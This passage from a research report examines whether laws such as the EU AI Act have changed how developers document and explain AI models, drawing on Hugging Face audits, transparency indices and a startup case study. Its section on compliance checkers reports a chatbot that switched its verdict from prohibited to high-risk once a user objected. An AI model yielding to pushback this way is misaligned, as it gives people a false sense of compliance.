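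| When does it apply? | Every refusal, with or without AI | When someone asks about a sufficiently automated decision | When the employer gives a tool enough weight |
| Who enforces it? | Federal regulators, now less active, and courts | National authorities and courts, often slowly | A city agency that relied on complaints |
| Who can complain? | The applicant, who can also sue | The person affected, who can also sue | Job seekers, with no right under the law to sue |
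| What can outsiders see? | The applicant sees the reasons but not whether they are true | The person sees the reply; the public sees nothing | Published audits, but not whether a missing one is a violation |

The most important difference is probably how easily a company can decide that a law doesn't apply. It is clear whether an American lender has refused an application, but an insurer can argue that a price isn't a decision, and a New York employer can avoid the law by changing the weight it gives a score. Precise requirements are of little use if companies can avoid them this way. Local Law 144 specifies its statistics more exactly than the other two laws specify their explanations, but most employers still published nothing.

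The number of explanations a company must give probably matters too. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year must be able to give reasons to any of them, so it needs software that produces the reasons, and its developers have to plan for that when they build the model. An insurer that gets a dozen GDPR requests a year can have an employee write each reply, so its developers have less reason to change anything, even though the GDPR duty is in some ways more demanding.

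Enforcement explains less of the changes in practice than one might expect. SCHUFA changed its score after facing a lawsuit, which suggests that a credible legal threat to a prominent company can matter more than many small complaints. But SCHUFA is only one company, and its business was scoring people. An insurer or employer for which scoring is a minor task might have hired a lawyer instead of changing its score.

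Three cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most. The laws apply to different industries in different places, and the American lending law has had about fifty years to take effect. The evidence isn't comparable either, since it consists mainly of tools and research methods for American lenders, letters for European insurers, and websites for New York employers. If researchers had sent 26 test applications to American lenders and checked every reason against the model, the lending law might look worse.

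Article 13 of the AI Act will require companies to design systems whose outputs their users can interpret. None of the three laws directly requires this, so their effects are weak evidence of how developers will respond. Studying those effects also can't identify the models that lenders rejected because nobody could work out how to write the refusal letters.

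## Has the EU AI Act changed what developers do so far?

The AI Act has led some developers to write more documentation, and the owners of two image generators say the Act was one reason they retired them. There is far less evidence that it has changed the kinds of models that developers build or improved their explanations. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so researchers can only study how companies prepare for them. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but much of the paperwork they require goes to the AI Office or to other companies, where researchers can't see it.

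### Searching for the Act on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, and it also hosts datasets and demonstration apps called Spaces. Owners describe what they share in a "card" and attach a short message to each change (a "commit"), and users comment in discussions. If developers are reacting to the Act in public, some of that should show up there.

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched all this text for the Act's name, its official number and the abbreviation "AIA". They covered public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models. Two coders read all 3,332 matches and sorted them by purpose, agreeing 96% of the time. They threw out more than half because the text wasn't in English or had nothing to do with the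 Act. For example, "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

| Text | Searched | Mention the Act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | About 4.2 million | 1,394 | 0.033% |
| Discussions | About 1 million | 41 | 0.004% |
| Commit messages | More than 70 million | 132 | 0.0002% |

Even among model cards, only about one in 2,000 mentions the Act.

Of the 1,394 cards, 1,129 (81%) mainly make a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners say their model complies, and others say compliance is the user's job. One owner warns that the system "may qualify as a high-risk AI system", leaving the user to find out whether it does. Few of these statements describe how the owner complied, so readers can't check most of them.

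Nine cards contain a claim that the Act, or part of it, doesn't apply. One owner argued that the model had used too little computing power in training to count as general-purpose, and cited a threshold of 10²³ operations as if it came from the Act, when it comes from non-binding Commission guidelines. A model below the threshold can still be used in a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool.

The discussions contain 15 accusations of breaking the Act, but one user wrote ten of them, and others reported that user for spam in three cases. Public pressure from other developers has therefore been weak so far.

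The clearest change in practice also comes from a discussion, in which the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that they had deprecated both models and no longer support them. They said they were tidying up their range of models and wanted "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". Both models date from 2022, so the company might have retired them soon anyway. The requirements it had in mind were probably those on marking AI-generated images and documenting models. If so, the Act affected which models stayed available, but not because anyone needed to explain an output.

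The Act has also led developers to build compliance tools. Of the 171 Spaces whose cards mention the Act, 75 offer such tools, including software that checks model cards for missing information.

### Why a silent card proves little

The 0.033% figure is a poor measure of compliance because a company can keep its technical documentation ready for the AI Office and give other developers the information they need without mentioning the Act on a public card. It can also publish a copyright policy and a training-data summary without saying which law requires them.

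Many of the 4.2 million cards also belong to projects that probably have no duties under the Act, such as a student's experiment. Nobody knows how many owners do have duties, so nobody can calculate what share comply. The search also left out repositories that are private or require permission to enter, and text in other languages. The researchers read commit messages and not the changes themselves, so they would have missed a developer who added logging because of the Act but wrote only "add logging".

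Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that not mentioning the Act doesn't prove a violation, but they find the omission striking because statements about the GDPR are common. They want Hugging Face to provide templates and an automatic check that tells owners when documentation is missing. That would help owners who don't know about the Act, but a template could also lead to thousands of identical compliance statements without any work to comply.

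A better test could sample models that clearly fall under the Act's duties, such as 200 general-purpose models released since August 2025, and check whether each has a public training-data summary. The Act requires developers to publish these summaries, so a missing one would be much stronger evidence of a violation than a model card that doesn't mention the Act.

### What model and dataset cards leave out

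Other researchers have checked what model cards contain, whether or not the cards mention the Act. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examines 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, test results and computing requirements. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the lowest share of the 11 topics. Developers mostly write for other developers, who want to know whether a model will run on their machines and how well it performs.

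Researchers used the Act's Annex IV and an earlier transparency index to design a scoring system, then had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models with it. The system doesn't score interpretability, so a company could get full marks without saying anything about how people can understand its model.

*Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026), a preliminary study focused mainly on privacy law, analysed 11,682 cards for datasets with at least 500 downloads each. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that only 3.47% of these cards (about 400) describe the source data and 6.81% (about 800) have a section on bias and limitations.

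The Act's data governance rules apply to providers of high-risk systems and don't start until December 2027, so these gaps don't show that dataset owners are breaking the Act. But the gaps will be a problem for those providers. A company that trains a CV-ranking tool on a popular dataset, for example, will have to document where the data came from, and in most cases the dataset's card won't include that information.

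Each of these audits covers the cards at only one point in time, so neither shows whether documentation has improved. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card. By September 2026 the share was 66%, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. The later count includes every card file, even empty ones, and software can create the file automatically. The rise may therefore have little to do with the Act or with better documentation.

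### Transparency scores fell before the duties started

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 makers of large models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that companies became a third less transparent. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, changed 36 and kept only 9. They also made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained into the model. Only 7 companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and the researchers had to search for information on the other 6.

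Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Act had little to do with these results. Companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models began, although they could still add information in August and September. Wan and colleagues think the Act had had minimal effect by then, so their scores are more useful as a baseline. They expect disclosure about training data to improve most, because the Act requires a public summary of that data. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies earned no points for describing the size, languages or other properties of their data.

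Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice, at least in part, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. Without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Companies that already disclose a lot may also be more willing to sign. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, scored lowest of those that signed the whole code.

The code may have influenced the content of some documents. Google's policy on dangerous capabilities now mentions harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the code, and disclose that one of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the code.

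Transparency scores also depend heavily on the questions used. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index, the joint lowest score, but around 80% in the automated system of Mamirov and colleagues, which placed it among the best companies. The two assessments covered different models, but the more important difference is probably that the automated system gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while the index puts much more emphasis on data, computing power and use.

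None of the index's 100 indicators measures whether a company can explain an output. The closest one covers whether users can see the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised data exist for tracking explainability over time. A big rise in the next transparency scores would therefore not show that explanations had improved.

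### How one startup turned the Act into tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from someone who worked in a development team, since public documents can't show what happens inside one. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a startup that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products aren't high-risk, but its managers decided to prepare in case future ones are.

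In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner at one company spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. They wrote down what they already did about each one, suggested what else they could do, and ranked the ideas by impact and effort. The company turned the results into a 12-month plan and added the tasks to the software it uses to manage its other work.

Some of the results were:

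| Requirement | What the team did or planned | How much was new? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Installed a tool that records each step the AI takes | New, but the team already wanted it for debugging |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Checked the product and found that it already did so | Only the written record |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Write up the existing review steps, with screenshots | Mostly the written record |
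| Interpretable design (Article 13) | Update the technical documentation for customers; later add quality indicators for users | Partly new |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Draw diagrams of the system and assign someone to maintain the documents | New, and mainly for the law |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Update the formal risk process | Mostly formalities, in the developers' view |

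Logging is the best example of a real change, because the team can now trace what went wrong when a customer reports an error. But the Act was not the main reason for it. At most, it helped the team do the work sooner and more thoroughly.

The Article 13 row is the most relevant to explainability. The team's first step was to update its documentation, and its later ideas included marking where content came from, but not SHAP or any other method for explaining outputs. This is consistent with reading Article 13 as a duty that good documentation can mostly satisfy. The team also didn't plan to replace the underlying model. The startup builds on models that other companies train, so it has little control over how interpretable they are.

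At least eight of the 14 first steps were to write or update documents and diagrams. The team's existing practice already partly or fully met at least six of the requirements. A researcher who compared only the company's files from before and after the workshop would have greatly overestimated the Act's effect on the product.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos noticed that developers took a requirement seriously if they thought it helped users or themselves, and treated it as box-ticking if they thought it helped only auditors. The developers rated the benefit of technical documentation, beyond compliance, as "negligible". Some developers became more positive during the workshop, and one came to see governance less as a "necessary evil", though nobody knows whether the change lasted.

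The study covers only one small company, and Jarvers was both its AI governance officer and the researcher, so colleagues may have been polite about his project. However, an outside facilitator helped run the workshop and took independent notes. The company already held two security and AI-management certificates, so it was better prepared than most startups and probably had less to change.

### Making existing habits official

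Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across larger and more varied organisations. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* presents their 12-item guideline for teams that work in cycles of two or three weeks. The guideline fits the Act's requirements into what these teams already use, such as regular reviews and the checklist for deciding when a piece of work is finished.

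Eleven practitioners, from fields including car manufacturing, insurance and public administration, rated each item from 1 to 5 and then gave interviews. They rated nearly every item highly, with a median of 4 or 5. Reviewing AI outputs under human oversight got a 5 for clarity, relevance and feasibility. Documenting how AI had influenced a piece of work got a 3 for feasibility, and one participant strongly disagreed that it was feasible.

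According to the interviews, much of the guideline describes what developers already do. One engineering manager said colleagues already checked AI-generated code in their normal reviews. For that team, complying with the oversight item would only mean adding a line to a checklist.

The participants judged the guideline without having to follow it for months, so their ratings show what they considered reasonable, not what they did. Schrader and colleagues cite better evidence of behaviour from an earlier study of three German organisations by Neumann and colleagues. One organisation had sorted its generative AI tools by the Act's risk levels, which affected which tools developers could use. But staff also bypassed company policies to keep working quickly, so a researcher who read only the policies would have overestimated the change.

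### Checkers that stop at the label

Developers without a lawyer often use an online compliance checker. The most popular one in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. This suggests that many people know about the Act and want to find out whether it affects them.

The study assessed 12 checkers. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which describe what providers of high-risk systems must do. Someone who used a checker on a CV-ranking tool would probably learn that the tool is high-risk, but would learn much less about how to make its outputs interpretable.

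Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaire-based checkers. On average, 65% of the sentences in the reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is justified because a checker doesn't have every fact, but the reports often lacked what would have made them useful, which is a statement of the missing fact and how it would change the answer.

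One chatbot first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. A developer who wanted permission to continue could have kept objecting until the answer changed. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools may give people a false sense of compliance. This harm is plausible, but they didn't measure it, since they didn't follow any developers to see what they did with the reports.

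### Other reasons to explain a model

Developers had reasons to want explanations before the Act required any. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts who work on explaining language software, most of them in companies, between December 2023 and September 2024. The experts' main motives were winning users' trust, understanding the model and finding bugs, and only one named compliance with regulations.

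Trust often mattered for commercial reasons. A consultant described clients, such as doctors, who were afraid to adopt a model that gave no reasons for its predictions, so explanations helped make the sale. Another expert built software that matches CVs to jobs, a kind of product the AI Act treats as high-risk. Explainability was a main requirement of that project, but the expert worked in the United States and gave debugging as the reason.

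Demand for explanations doesn't guarantee good ones. All 15 experts used methods of the same type as SHAP and LIME, and 11 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes. Some of the experts in industry said they couldn't tell what laws such as the AI Act would require of them. The interviews took place before most companies had started preparing seriously, so regulation may be a more common motive now.

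Customers are also a likely cause of the high scores in the transparency index. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they ask more questions. IBM advertises its models to them as trustworthy. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025 without signing the EU's code.

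Reputation seems to be a weaker motive. Five of the largest developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. That would explain why they publish their usage policies, which does them little harm, but say little about their training data, which could help competitors or people suing them over copyright.

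The reasons companies give for studying the inside of models have more to do with safety. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its effort to safety research. Mamirov and colleagues note that the document Anthropic published with Claude 4.5 reports interpretability studies alongside tests for cheating and other dangerous behaviour. The interpretability company Goodfire also has a commercial motive. This work could help in applying the AI Act if a company gives the results to the AI Office, but that wouldn't mean the Act had caused the work.

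### Does the Act waste developers' time?

Critics of the Act say that it diverts effort into paperwork, and the startup's staff partly agree. After the workshop, seven of the eight said that AI governance competes with improving the product for limited time and resources. They placed technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in a category called "Money Pit", for work that takes a lot of effort and has little impact. Two of the practitioners in the guideline study also warned that strict rules or documentation duties can slow development.

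These are opinions about cost rather than measurements. The workshop took 12 hours of staff time, eight people for an hour and a half, which management considered the most the company could spare. A year of additional tasks would plausibly hurt a firm that size, but the study gives no total for the hours involved. The same extra work wouldn't matter much to a bank with a compliance department.

Developers are not the best judges of what documentation is worth. A technical file is supposed to let a regulator check a system that the company has an incentive to praise. If the file helps an investigator discover that a hiring tool works badly for older applicants, it is useful even if it saves engineers no time. Complaints about documentation are stronger when nobody can say what the file should contain. The Act provides for a simplified form for small companies, but one startup was still waiting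 for it and didn't know whether to write the full documentation or hold off.

The evidence that the Act delays or blocks products is thin. Tao and colleagues mention that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU and blamed regulatory uncertainty. That could include data-protection law as well as the AI Act, and a company that wants lighter rules has an interest in blaming them. The owners of the two Stable Diffusion models named the Act itself as a reason for retiring them, but they also had a reason unrelated to regulation. Judging by the companies' stated reasons, neither case involved a duty to explain outputs.

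### What the postponement may have interrupted

The startup workshop and the guideline interviews both took place in autumn 2025, when companies still expected the high-risk duties to start in August 2026. They show how people prepared for a deadline that was later postponed by 16 months or more. Even then, most of the 11 practitioners rated their knowledge of the Act as medium or lower.

The startup's rankings suggest which preparations a delay would interrupt. The team wanted the logging tool for its own purposes, so it had no reason to stop using it. Diagrams and formal risk records would be the easiest tasks to put off, because the developers saw them as work for auditors. If other companies think the same way, the postponement will have set back documentation the most, including the records of design choices that a regulator would need to ask why a company chose a black box. This is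 a guess from one team's priorities. A researcher could test it by checking which tasks on its 12-month plan the startup has finished.

The EU didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the postponement can't explain why owners on Hugging Face don't mention them. It could partly explain why they don't mention the duties for high-risk systems. An owner who had planned to add a section on human oversight by August 2026 could reasonably have left it until next year.
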